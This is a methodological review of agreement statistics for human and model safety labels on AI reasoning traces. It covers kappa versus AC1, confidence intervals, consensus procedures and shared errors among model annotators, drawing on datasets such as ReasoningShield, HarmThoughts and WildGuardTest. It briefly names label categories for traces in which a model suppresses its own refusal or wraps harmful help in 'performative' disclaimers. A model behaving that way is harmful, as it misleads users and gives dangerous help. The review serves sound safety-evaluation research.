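For K labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives AC1's chance agreement as P_e = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k). With two labels, this is 1 minus the chance agreement of Scott's pi. As one label becomes rarer, kappa's chance correction grows and AC1's shrinks.

Fleiss' kappa and AC1 also differ widely in some real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question about completeness in only 11.8% of cases. For that question, Fleiss' kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. These figures imply raw agreement of about 88%.

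### Which coefficient to prefer

The argument for AC1 is that an agreement coefficient should depend on the annotators, whereas kappa also depends on the share of unsafe items in the dataset. Gwet considers two annotators who are equally accurate on positive (here, unsafe) and negative items and make their errors independently. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of items regardless of how many are unsafe. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 when half the items are unsafe, 0.45 when 5% are and 0.14 when 1% are.

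The fall in kappa does, however, reflect a problem with the labels. In a set of 1,000 traces with 50 unsafe ones, each of these annotators correctly flags about 48 traces and wrongly flags about 48 safe ones, so half of their "unsafe" labels are wrong. If only 10 traces are unsafe, about five in six "unsafe" labels are wrong. This matters to anyone training a classifier on the labels, but it can't be inferred from the raw agreement of 90.5%.

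AC1 also assumes that annotators who aren't sure choose a label as if by tossing a fair coin. But annotators who have stopped reading a mostly safe dataset probably just click "safe". Suppose both annotators ignore the text and each marks a random 7% of traces unsafe. Their expected raw agreement is 0.87 and their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is 0.85. The AC1 for the annotators in the mostly safe set was only slightly higher, at 0.89. Menzner and Leidner describe this as a property of AC1's model, and warn that AC1 and kappa measure different things.

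*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment meant to settle the dispute, in which over 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much of the agreement came from guessing. They assembled the ratings into 384 sessions of 100 paired judgments, which varied in difficulty, number of categories and skew. Raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 explained 72%, and kappa and alpha only 31%. Kappa averaged 0.04 in the most skewed sessions and 0.37 in the balanced ones, although true reliability was about 0.55 in both.

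Zhao and colleagues' results are good evidence that kappa can overestimate guessing when people are trying to answer correctly, but weaker evidence about safety labels. They defined true reliability as raw agreement minus the agreements that came from guessing. Those averaged only 13 percentage points, so the definition favored raw agreement. They also built the sessions by resampling ratings afterwards, so the raters had little chance to learn that one answer was nearly always right and start choosing it by default, as annotators who read safe traces all day can.

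Some recent papers report several coefficients. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tests a pipeline for tracking AI harms through social media comments, gives raw agreement, kappa and AC1, all calculated before the two annotators discussed their differences. Discussing differences or removing disputed items raises the figures. In some subsets kappa was exactly 0 because one annotator had chosen the same label for everything. The paper attributes the low kappas to the kappa paradox and concludes from AC1 and raw agreement that reliability was strong. That conclusion is too strong for those subsets, because if an annotator never uses the second label, we can't tell from the data whether they would recognise a case that deserved it.

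Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before looking at the results, and reporting raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. For a yes-or-no safety label, the table of counts is the most useful thing to publish. Suppose two annotators both call 2 traces unsafe and 88 safe, and each calls 5 others unsafe that the other calls safe. Readers can calculate kappa or AC1 from these counts, and see that the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 12 traces that either of them called unsafe.

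### Reading published percentages

Many datasets report only a percentage. BeaverTails, one of the sources of GuardZoo, is a large set of question–answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, report 81.68% agreement on this label, with 55.36% of the data labelled unsafe and 44.64% safe. A rough conversion to kappa is:

P_e = 0.5536² + 0.4464² = 0.506

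κ = (0.8168 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.63

This assumes that the 55/45 split describes individual annotations, which is reasonable because the dataset's 333,963 entries cover 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, or about 3.3 annotations per pair. It also assumes that 81.68% is the share of annotator pairs who agreed. This second assumption matters much more, because Ji and colleagues report the figure without a formula. With three annotators per item, kappa would be about 0.26 if 81.68% was their average agreement with the majority, and about 0.75 if it was the share of items on which all three agreed.

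The crowdworkers also ranked answers to the same question, and agreed on 62.39% of comparisons for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness. They agreed much less often on which of two answers was safer than on whether a single answer was safe, where they mostly agreed. If each comparison had two possible outcomes, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the kappas would be about 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness.

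Agreement percentages for different questions are hard to compare, even within one study. In *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools. Exact agreement was 98.6% on whether the agent had misused a tool and 49.6% on how helpful it had been. The first question has two possible answers and the second has four (0 to 3), so guessing produces more matches on the first. The rarity of misuse matters even more. If annotators flagged misuse in half the records, 98.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.97, but if they flagged it in 1% of records, kappa would be 0.29. Agreement could be 98.6% even if they never flagged the same record, in which case kappa would be about 0.

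If the four helpfulness scores were equally common, agreement by chance would be 25% and kappa would be about 0.33. Yang and colleagues also report that two scores were at most one point apart 68.2% of the time. This more lenient measure makes the result look better than it is, because random scores spread evenly over four levels are within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

When Yang and colleagues compare human scores with those of the model that judges the agents, they count neighbouring scores as agreement because such differences often reflect how strict a scorer is and leave the decision unchanged. But their benchmark converts scores to a pass or a fail, and the neighbouring scores 1 and 2 give opposite results because a 2 is a pass. Scores two or more points apart always give opposite results, so the human annotators contradicted each other on helpfulness in at least 31.8%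 of comparisons. On the risk of the agent's actions, exact agreement was 91.5% and agreement within one point was 91.7%, so annotators rarely disagreed, but when they did, their scores nearly always gave opposite results.

Percentage agreement is also misleading when annotators can tick several kinds of harm for one text. If there are 14 categories and two annotators each tick a different one, they still agree that the other 12 don't apply, which is 86% agreement. In a real example from Menzner and Leidner, three people marked news sentences for 31 types of bias. On one sentence, the first annotator chose none of the types that either of the others chose, but average agreement was 89%. Adding irrelevant categories to the list would raise it further.

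A single coefficient for all the categories only partly solves this. Menzner and Leidner show that this pooled coefficient is an average of the kappas for the separate categories, weighted by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of items that annotators assign to the category. A category that annotators tick half the time therefore gets about 25 times the weight of one that they tick 1% of the time. In safety data, good agreement on a common category such as insults can hide poor agreement on a rarer and more serious one, unless the paper reports agreement for each category separately.

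### Intervals and clustering

An agreement coefficient is estimated from a sample of items, so another sample would give a different value. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much the value could vary. Researchers often calculate one by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled items, with repeats allowed, recalculate the coefficient, and do this thousands of times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

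Kappa has a wider confidence interval when one label is rare. By the usual large-sample formula, the interval is about 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced set, where kappa is 0.80, and about −0.09 to 0.56 for the mostly safe set, where kappa is 0.23. The second interval is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to moderate agreement. Both sets contain 100 items, but the estimate for the mostly safe set depends almost entirely on the 12 traces that at least one annotator labelled unsafe.

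These calculations treat the items as independent, and sentences from one reasoning trace are not. If a trace drifts between fiction and instructions, annotators may split on many of its sentences for the same reason. The 691 human-labelled sentences in *HarmThoughts*, for example, average 53 per trace. Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for such cases:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

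The equivalent number of independent sentences is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of sentences, m is the average number per trace, and ρ is the correlation between sentences in the same trace. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 691 sentences carry about as much information as 691 / (1 + 52.2 × 0.1) ≈ 110 independent ones, so the confidence interval should be about two and a half times as wide as it would be if all the sentences were independent. The true correlation could be quite different, and the equivalent number would be about 340 at a ρ of 0.02 but only about 40 at 0.3. Two groups of annotators labelled separate parts of this sample, seven traces and six, and got Fleiss' kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. With so few traces, the difference may not be due to the annotators at all.

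Yang and colleagues account well for the dependence between comparisons. Their tasks come in families of four variants on the same scenario, and they resample whole families. In one check, four people labelled 100 families, which produced 1,800 pairwise comparisons and 96.4% agreement, with an interval of 94.2% to 98.3%. Treating the comparisons as independent would have given an interval of about 95.5% to 97.3%, less than half as wide. Judging by the widths of these intervals, the 1,800 comparisons gave about as much precision as roughly 300 independent ones.

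Most confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of annotators. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, notes that existing formulas accounted for the sampling of items but not of raters. If three experts label thousands of traces, the interval for their kappa will be very narrow, but it applies only to those three experts, and another three might agree much less.

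### What the thresholds are worth

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. The most popular scale, from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch, calls values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide. They didn't base the divisions on how much a given amount of disagreement damages a dataset.

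Krippendorff sets stricter thresholds, recommending that researchers rely on data only when alpha is at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. These thresholds come from content analysis, in which people sort material from newspapers and broadcasts into categories. They were first used to decide which variables to report in a 1969 study of violence on television. They are a sensible convention, but they too come from practice in one field and have no special connection to safety labels.

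Authors sometimes apply these scales to the wrong coefficient. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, reports AC1 values from 0.782 to 0.947 for its quality checks and describes them as "substantial to near-perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. The lowest value, 0.782, is for surgery videos, where raw agreement was 83%. If the checkers chose between two labels, these two figures imply a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, which is "fair" on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that interpreting AC1 with this scale is inappropriate.

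An agreement coefficient usually describes a single annotator, so final labels that combine several annotators' grades can be reliable even when the coefficient is below the threshold. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, with an interval of 0.535 to 0.604, well below Krippendorff's minimum. The analyses used a panel's average grade, which had a reliability of 0.802. Averaging cancels out some of the annotators' individual errors but doesn't remove the errors they share.

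Whether labels are good enough depends on how many are wrong and what people will use them for. When two annotators give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. The balanced set and the mostly safe set each have 10 disputed traces, so at least 10 of the 200 labels in each set are wrong. The balanced set's kappa of 0.80 is "substantial" and reaches Krippendorff's higher threshold, but an error rate of 5% or more could still be too high for comparing two classifiers whose scores differ by two points. The mostly safe set's kappa of 0.23 is too low on any scale, and its "unsafe" labels are close to useless. But a developer who only needs safe traces could reasonably use the 88 that both annotators called safe.

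## How people label reasoning traces and how well they agree

Teams that label reasoning traces usually recruit annotators, write a guideline, practise on a few items, label independently and settle disagreements. Some then drop any items still in dispute. Each step can raise or lower the agreement figure, and papers often don't report the step at which it was calculated. ReasoningShield is a useful example because three people labelled all 2,200 of its test traces and the paper describes most of what they did.

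### Recruiting annotators

Li and colleagues used three AI safety experts. One had more than ten years of research experience and had contributed to national policy on generative AI, and the other two had more than two years each. Experts like these can probably recognise a usable detail about network security, for example, that an untrained reader would miss.

Other teams recruited more widely and tested candidates first. For *HarmThoughts*, 12 candidates labelled individual sentences with the dataset's behaviour labels, without help from AI tools, and the team took the eight who scored above 60%. Rao and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and accepted candidates who matched the researchers' own answers on at least 80% of a screening task. The 60% threshold may be at least as hard to meet, because someone guessing would be right about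 one time in 16 on the *HarmThoughts* test, compared with about half the time on a yes-or-no question.

Screening selects people who already interpret the guideline as its writers do. This helps keep labels faithful to the guideline, but it also raises agreement by excluding people who would have disagreed. Another weakness of the *HarmThoughts* test is that it showed each sentence on its own, when the right label in a real trace can depend on the surrounding sentences.

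### What the guideline asks for

The manual for ReasoningShield defines the three safety levels and gives example cases and rules for difficult ones, such as how to tell risky reasoning from a neutral hypothetical discussion. The experts used a labelling tool that let them mark separate segments, so they could record a risk in the middle of a trace even if the answer was harmless.

The definitions in the manual for people seem to differ from the instructions that Li and colleagues gave to their model annotators. Under the model instructions, the invented trace about finding a former partner gets 0.5 even though it ends with a refusal. The manual describes a potentially harmful trace as one that implies risky content "without clear denial", and this trace ends with a clear denial. But it isn't safe under the manual either, since a safe trace has no hints of risk. Unless the rules for difficult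 cases cover traces that disclose something and then refuse, the experts had to decide for themselves how to label them.

*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three numbers for a dataset of requests with images, but defines the middle level differently. Its 0.5 covers output that shows an intention to help with harm but gives no concrete steps, as well as harmless advice that someone could misuse. Its annotators also judge the request, trace and answer together. Two datasets can therefore both have agreement figures for "three safety levels" even though their annotators answered different questions.

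Under the *HarmThoughts* guideline, annotators label each sentence by what it does in the trace, which can depend on later text. The paper's example is "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution." If the model then refuses, the sentence is a risk acknowledgement, which belongs to the safety-preserving group. If the model then gives harmful help, the same sentence is "performative safety", a label in the harmful group for disclaimers that accompany harm. Annotators therefore can't choose between the two labels without reading ahead. The definitions also set no limit on how far ahead to look, so annotators could reasonably disagree about a trace in which the model gives the warning, spends ten sentences on the user's motives and then complies.

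Annotators also need to agree on where each unit begins and ends. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which labels the steps in reasoning traces without regard to safety, gave all its annotators the same hand-made segmentation so that differences in segmentation couldn't affect the agreement figure. They still confused neighbouring labels. One annotator marked a sentence about using the midpoint formula as reasoning and another marked it as planning; the sentence both announces a step and partly carries it out. *HarmThoughts* has a similar boundary between announcing part of a harmful task and supplying the knowledge for it. Its segmentation is also imperfect. In one published example, a paragraph-long "sentence" moves from the model's confusion about the question to an explanation, but it can have only one label.

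### Calibration

Before labelling the real data, the three ReasoningShield experts reviewed the manual together, then independently labelled 50 practice items. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71. They then discussed their differences until it reached 0.80.

If the practice items had the same mix of levels as the test set, the rise in kappa from 0.71 to 0.80 would mean that discussion settled only about four of the 50 items, reducing the experts' disagreements from about 13 to about nine. With so few items, the 95% interval for the initial kappa runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.85, which includes 0.80.

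The 0.80 also seems to have been measured on the same 50 items after the experts had discussed them. Discussion can improve agreement because people understand a rule better or because one of them gives way, and telling these apart requires labelling new items. On the two new sets that the experts labelled next, Li and colleagues report kappas of 0.72 and 0.75, which are closer to the figure from before the discussion. When these experts work alone, their agreement is probably a little above 0.7.

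Agreement on traces can start much lower. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), a study of logic problems, annotators labelled the kind of reasoning in each trace. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 for a reasoning model and 0.15 for a non-reasoning one. After relabelling under a revised scheme, it was 0.48 and 0.19. Only the reasoning model's figure rose much, which suggests that the new scheme picked out cues that were present in its traces and mostly missing from the other model's. Both figures should have risen if the annotators had simply moved towards each other's opinions. All four figures are rough because the study used 34 responses from each model.

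### From independent labels to consensus

For the formal labelling, the three experts each labelled every item independently. The team settled ambiguous cases by majority vote and group discussion, and kept only items with a final consensus. Li and colleagues then calculated kappa on the full set of annotated samples, "using the final consensus labels", and got 0.72 for the pilot study and 0.75 for the test set.

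The quoted phrase does not make clear which labels were used to calculate kappa. A consensus gives each item one label, but kappa requires at least two labels per item. If every expert had adopted the consensus, kappa would be exactly 1. The calculation must therefore have used some labels on which the experts still differed. These could be their original labels on all items, their labels after discussion, or their original labels on only the retained items.

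Suppose three annotators label 100 traces as safe or unsafe, using each label equally often overall. They are unanimous on 80 traces and split two to one on 20. Each unanimous trace counts as 1 and each split trace as 1/3, so raw agreement is (80 + 20/3)/100 = 0.867. With chance agreement of 0.5, Fleiss' kappa is 0.73. Other ways of measuring agreement can give much higher figures for the same labels.

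| Labels used in the calculation | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Independent labels on all 100 traces | 0.73 |
| Independent labels, after the team drops ten of the split traces | 0.85 |
| All 100 traces, after ten of the dissenters change their labels | 0.87 |
| Each annotator's independent labels compared with the majority label | 0.87 |
| All 100 traces, after every dissenter adopts the majority label | 1.00 |

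Only the 0.73 measures how consistently the annotators applied the guideline. The higher figures are correct, but they measure other things. For example, dropping ten traces the annotators disagreed on makes the dataset cleaner but doesn't make the annotators better at labelling. They would still disagree on a fifth of new traces from the same source.

How much dropping traces raised ReasoningShield's kappa depends on how many the team dropped, which the paper doesn't report. Its main text says the team excluded traces on which fewer than two experts agreed, which would remove only traces that received all three levels. In the pilot, the three model annotators split this way on just under 3% of items. If the experts did so equally often, a kappa of 0.75 on the remaining traces would correspond to about 0.71 on all traces. If they split three ways on 10%, the kappa on all traces would be about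 0.61.

Even if the kappa of 0.75 measures agreement between independent labels, many gold labels come from a split vote. Given the test set's mix of levels, this kappa implies that one expert disagreed with the other two on about 480 of the 2,200 traces. A 2–1 vote is a reasonable way to choose a label, but when a classifier's label is counted as wrong on one of these traces, it may match the third expert's.

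The three-level kappa also doesn't show how well the experts agreed on the binary labels used in most of the paper's tests, which count "potentially harmful" as unsafe. If the experts disagreed only between "potentially harmful" and "harmful", their binary labels matched perfectly, but if they disagreed only between "safe" and "potentially harmful", the binary kappa would be about 0.71. The trained classifier was right on 98.9% of harmful traces, 89.6% of safe ones and 81.7% of potentially harmful ones, and Li and colleagues report that hedging phrases such as "theoretically speaking" could lead it to label a potentially harmful trace as safe. People may also have trouble telling those two levels apart, although the classifier's mistakes are weak evidence of that.

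*HarmThoughts* is clearer about when it measured agreement. Its two groups of four annotators reached kappas of 0.74 and 0.80 before a joint review settled their differences. Assuming the label frequencies of the full dataset, two annotators chose the same one of 16 labels for about 79% and 84% of sentences, which is impressive for labels this fine.

Agreement may well be lower on new traces, though. The team developed its 16 labels by studying 691 sentences from 13 traces, and the two groups labelled the same number of sentences and traces. These were almost certainly the same sentences, so the team tested the labels on the text it had fitted them to. During the joint review, the annotators and researchers also refined the definitions and added rules for telling similar labels apart. The published guideline is therefore probably better than the version used for the kappas, but nobody has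 reported how well people agree when they use it.

The sample is also too small to test the rare labels. "Refusal suppression", in which a model recognises that it should refuse but overrides that judgement, makes up 0.52% of the full dataset. At that rate, the human-labelled set would contain about four examples, divided between two groups, and the annotators could have disagreed about all of them with almost no effect on kappa.

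Some studies of AI agents report the order of labelling and adjudication more clearly. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, two experts labelled 198 outputs without seeing the model's name, the reference label or each other's judgment. The paper reports their agreement before a third expert adjudicated. On the 40 borderline cases, the experts agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75 and an interval from 0.57 to 0.91. The interval for the remaining, representative cases, 0.69 to 0.87, lies inside that range, so the sample is too small to show whether borderline cases were harder to label.

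Dropping disputed items does little damage when the paper reports how many there were. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 records of computer-using agents. The team removed the other six before comparing a model judge with the human labels, and the judge matched 202 of the remaining 210 (96.2%). Readers can calculate from these counts that the judge's agreement with either annotator on all 216 records must be between 93.5% and 96.3%.

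### When the first votes all differ

Xiang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 among three experts, almost the same as for the ReasoningShield test set. But they measured it only on items whose "initial votes" had split 1:1:1, with one vote for each safety level. For those votes, no pair agrees, so raw agreement is 0. Each level has a third of the votes, which makes chance agreement 1/3:

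κ = (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5

The same items have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for one set of votes and −0.5 for another, which is the lowest value possible with three annotators.

Elsewhere in the paper, "initial votes" means the votes of the three model annotators. If it means the same here, the −0.5 describes the models' votes, and the experts agreed well on items on which the models had completely disagreed. That would be encouraging, because it would mean that people can settle many cases that models can't. But if the initial votes were the experts' own, the 0.74 must come from labels they changed afterwards, probably through discussion.

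For the 287 training items with a three-way split, the experts read the three analyses the models had written, one in favour of each level, and selected a correct one and a typical incorrect one. If the 0.74 agreement figure comes from this task, it could partly reflect how well the analyses were written, since a well-argued one could have persuaded all three experts.

The 0.74 figure also can't be generalized to the whole dataset, because those 287 items are 2.9% of the training data and the paper doesn't report agreement between people on items where two or three models agreed. Items on which all three models disagreed might be unusually hard for people too, or the models might have disagreed for reasons that don't affect people, such as misreading an image. Agreement on the remaining 97% could therefore be higher or lower.

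### Are traces easier to label than answers?

WildGuardTest, the test set of WildGuardMix, contains ordinary prompts and responses without reasoning traces. Three annotators answered three questions about each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Rao and colleagues report kappas of 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 for whether the response was harmful and 0.72 for whether the response was a refusal. The two harm kappas are clearly lower than the figures for traces.

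| Dataset | What people labelled | Annotators | Fleiss' kappa | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoningShield, practice | 50 items, three levels | Three experts | 0.71, then 0.80 | Before and after discussion |
| ReasoningShield, pilot | 800 answers and 800 traces | The same three | 0.72 | Unclear |
| ReasoningShield, test | 2,200 traces, three levels | The same three | 0.75 | Unclear |
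| *HarmThoughts* | 691 sentences, 16 labels | Two groups of four | 0.74 and 0.80 | Before joint review |
| GuardTrace | Items with a 1:1:1 split | Three experts | 0.74 | Unclear |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 prompts with responses | Three crowdworkers per pair | 0.55, 0.72 and 0.50 | Apparently before removal |

Differences in annotators, prompts and answer options could explain why agreement was higher on the trace datasets than on WildGuardTest, so the gap doesn't show that traces are easier to label. The trace datasets mostly used experts who had practised together, while WildGuardTest used crowdworkers who probably never met. Many WildGuardTest prompts are adversarial, written by people or models to hide what they ask for. Its annotators could also answer "unsure", which counts as a disagreement with anyone who chose a side. Three experts with the same doubt who had to choose a level would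 have guessed, and some of their guesses would have matched.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Rao and colleagues built the dataset from harmful and harmless prompts, with a refusal and a compliant answer for each. If half the prompts are harmful, then probably about a quarter of the responses are, since only a compliant answer to a harmful prompt is likely to be harmful. At those rates, the kappa of 0.55 for prompts corresponds to raw agreement of about 78%, and the kappa of 0.50 for responses corresponds to about 81%. The annotators may therefore have agreed slightly more often about whether responses were harmful than about whether prompts were, even though the kappa for responses is lower.

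The comparison within WildGuardTest is more useful because the same people read the same texts. They agreed more about refusals than about harm, probably in part because the guideline has more specific rules for refusals. It lists three kinds of response that count as refusals and six that don't, such as a response that refuses and then complies anyway. For harm, it lists broad topics and leaves anything that doesn't fit to the annotators' common sense. Refusal may also be easier to recognise.

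Those rules wouldn't transfer directly to traces. The guideline covers a response that refuses first and complies later, but in the traces that are hard to label, the model often complies first. The closest category is selective refusal, in which the model helps with one part of a request and declines another. Under that rule, the invented trace would correctly count as a refusal, but the rule doesn't cover how to label the hints that came before the refusal.

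In a fair test, the same people would label traces and answers to the same questions under one guideline, and the two kappas would be reported separately. Li and colleagues nearly did this in a pilot study that covered both answers and traces from the same four models, but they report only a combined kappa of 0.72. Anyone with the original labels could quickly calculate the two kappas separately.

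For *TRACE*, people relabelled 1,000 items, and their labels matched the dataset's existing ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. That figure doesn't belong in this comparison because it doesn't show how often two people would agree. Annotators also had to quote the passage that justified each safety judgment, which makes it harder to skip the middle of a text. Other projects could adopt this requirement.

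### Length, fatigue and exposure to harm

Traces take longer to read than answers. Li and colleagues found that unsafe answers were nearly all under 250 tokens in BeaverTails and mostly under 500 in WildGuardTest, while some unsafe traces exceeded 3,000. The traces also contained more words such as "wait" and "however". These words mark points where the model changes direction and the annotator may have to revise an opinion.

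There is little direct evidence about how people cope with reading reasoning traces. The best comes from *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), in which annotators read traces and predicted whether the final answer would be safe. They described the work as mentally taxing. One likened 100 labeled traces to a book and estimated that studying them properly would take at least 12 hours, or about seven minutes per trace.

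Rao and colleagues paid annotators $4,305 at an average of $17.78 an hour, which comes to about 242 hours. Each of the 1,725 pairs was read three times, so the 5,175 readings averaged under three minutes each, and even less if some of the money went to screening or other checks. At seven minutes per trace, each ReasoningShield expert would have needed more than 250 hours for the test set alone. ReasoningShield doesn't report how long the experts took. If they read much faster than that, they may have skimmed, and a high kappa wouldn't rule that out.

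The prediction study also found that annotators who first trained on labelled examples were less accurate and agreed with each other less than annotators who had no training. The trained group may have been tired, or may have learned patterns from the examples that didn't hold for new traces. Predicting what a model will do next differs from labelling its trace, because even a careful reader can't always tell from the trace what the model will do. But the result is still a reason to use new traces to check whether training has worked.

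Annotators also read a lot of harmful text. Rao and colleagues warned candidates about offensive content before they accepted the work, and limited each participant to 20 tasks per study. The three ReasoningShield experts each read all 2,200 test traces, of which 962 were labelled harmful or potentially harmful. Long exposure could make people quicker to see harm or slower to react to it. If it shifted all three experts' standards in the same way, their agreement would stay high. Comparing early and late labels would be a simple way to look for such a change, but none of the four datasets includes this comparison.

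## How models label the data and how people check them

One person would need more than 800 hours to read the 7,000 training traces in ReasoningShield once, at seven minutes per trace. Most teams therefore have models label most of the data and people check part of it. How far the labels can be trusted depends on which items people check and what they can see when deciding.

### Three ways to use model annotators

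The simplest design gives one model the guideline and accepts its answers. For each sentence, the *HarmThoughts* team sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original request, the whole trace with the sentence highlighted, the definitions of the 16 labels and some human-labelled examples. Claude's output averaged about five tokens per sentence, enough for a label but not for a reason. This design is cheap and applies one interpretation of the guideline throughout. But if the model misapplies a definition, it will probably do so in thousands of sentences, and nothing in the output marks them as doubtful.

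For *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues labeled the data by a majority vote of three models. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 the request, trace and answer together. Each model marked each of the three texts as safe or unsafe and quoted passages in support, and the majority's label became the gold label. Three votes between two labels always produce a majority, so disagreement between the models never sends an item to a person. A program checks whether the passages quoted by the majority occur word for word in the text, and people relabel the text if none of them does.

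If the models split two to one, the trace keeps the majority label as long as one of the two models that chose it quoted accurately. A unanimous label still goes to a person if all three models paraphrased. This check catches invented evidence, but an accurate quotation can still be a poor reason for the label. The models also saw the answer when they labelled the trace, so a polite refusal could have made the trace look safer.

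In the third design, people settle disagreements between the models. Li and colleagues labelled the training set of ReasoningShield with Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. They instructed each model to work out the intent of the request and the kind of harm, go through the trace sentence by sentence, and then choose one of the three levels. People settled only the cases in which all three models chose different levels, whereas in GuardZoo they settled every disagreement. Under either rule, people don't review items on which all the models agree, so they miss any errors the models share.

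### Mistakes that models share

Suppose three models label 10,000 items as safe or unsafe, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the items, which is 10. Now suppose 400 of each model's 1,000 errors are on the same items, perhaps traces that disclose something harmful and then end in a refusal. If each model's other 600 errors fall independently among the remaining 9,600 items, all three are wrong on about two more, for a total of about 402.

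| Out of 10,000 items | Independent errors | 4 of 10 points shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels from one model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels after a majority vote | 280 | 508 |
| Items with a disagreement, sent to people | 2,700 | 1,688 |
| Wrong labels left if people settle every disagreement correctly | 10 | 402 |

The models are equally accurate in both columns. When they share errors, they disagree less, so the project costs less and its consistency figures look better, but there are 40 times as many hidden mistakes. Hiring better annotators would not help, because they would never see the items with those mistakes.

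To find mistakes the models share, people have to label a random sample of the unanimous items without seeing the models' label. In a sample of 300, they would expect to find about 15 mistakes if the models tend to make the same ones, and probably none if the models make mistakes independently. Labeling 300 items is much less work than labeling the 1,688 disputed ones.

Nobody has published how much the errors of the three ReasoningShield annotator models overlap, but a test in the same paper suggests that the errors are not independent. Li and colleagues also ran the three models as ordinary classifiers on 600 answers from BeaverTails and WildGuardTest, with human labels as the standard. Calculating from the reported accuracy, F1 and number of unsafe answers, Qwen flagged about 23% of the safe answers, Mistral 40% and Gemma 51%. They missed only about 9%, 7% and 4% of the unsafe ones.

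All three models erred towards "unsafe", so their mistakes were concentrated on the same 271 safe answers. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over all 600 answers, all three would be expected to mislabel about five of the same answers. With the shared bias but otherwise independent errors, the expected number is about 13. Any further overlap, such as all three mislabelling safe answers on the same topic, would increase that number.

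The full annotation instructions seem to have removed most of this tendency to flag safe texts. When Li and colleagues tested the three-model vote on their pilot data, it flagged only about 8% of the safe texts, judging by its precision and recall. The two tests used different texts, so some of the improvement may come from the pilot texts being easier.

Choosing models that disagree more doesn't solve the problem either, because they may disagree only about what the task is. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used a majority vote of three safety classifiers, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, to label answers to harmful questions. Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of the answers about fraud and scams and WildGuard flagged 16.2%, but ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. ShieldGemma was checking four policies, none of which clearly covers fraud: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech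 and sexually explicit material. An answer on that topic therefore almost always needed flags from both Llama Guard and WildGuard to count as unsafe.

### What the validation figures measure

Li and colleagues report that their three annotator models were consistent on 97.3% of the pilot data, meaning that at least two of the three chose the same level. This standard is easy to meet by chance. If three models pick among three levels at random, the chance that all three differ is 6/27, so at least two agree 78% of the time. If they pick at random but use each level about as often as it appears in the finished training set, at least two agree 81% of the time.

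The rate of unanimous agreement is more informative. All three models agreed on 62% of the training traces, compared with the 11% expected if each had picked at random from equally common safety levels. The team selected those traces partly to balance the levels, so the rate for unselected traces could be different. Neither percentage measures whether the labels are correct.

The stronger figure is the vote's 92.3% accuracy against human labels. Chance agreement would be only about 51%, so this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.84. But the figure covers less than it seems to, for several reasons.

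- The accuracy comes with a precision and a recall, so it apparently treats the labels as safe or unsafe. The consistency rate must use all three levels, because with two labels it would always be 100%. The accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the vote separates "potentially harmful" from "harmful".
- The pilot data are half answers and half traces, and the paper gives one figure for both. If the vote were right on 96% of answers, it would be right on less than 89% of traces.
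- The pilot texts came from Claude, Gemini, Grok and Doubao. The training traces came from four open models, which may write differently.
- The team had kept only items on which the experts reached a final consensus, so the most disputed items may be missing.

If the 7.7% error rate carried over to the 7,000 training labels, about 540 of them would be wrong. People relabelled only the three-way splits, perhaps 190 items, so most of the errors would remain.

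*HarmThoughts* compares how often each of its 16 labels occurs in the human-labelled and the Claude-labelled sentences. The two distributions are similar, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.035 bits, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 bit means distributions with no label in common. The paper takes this as a sign of strong annotation consistency.

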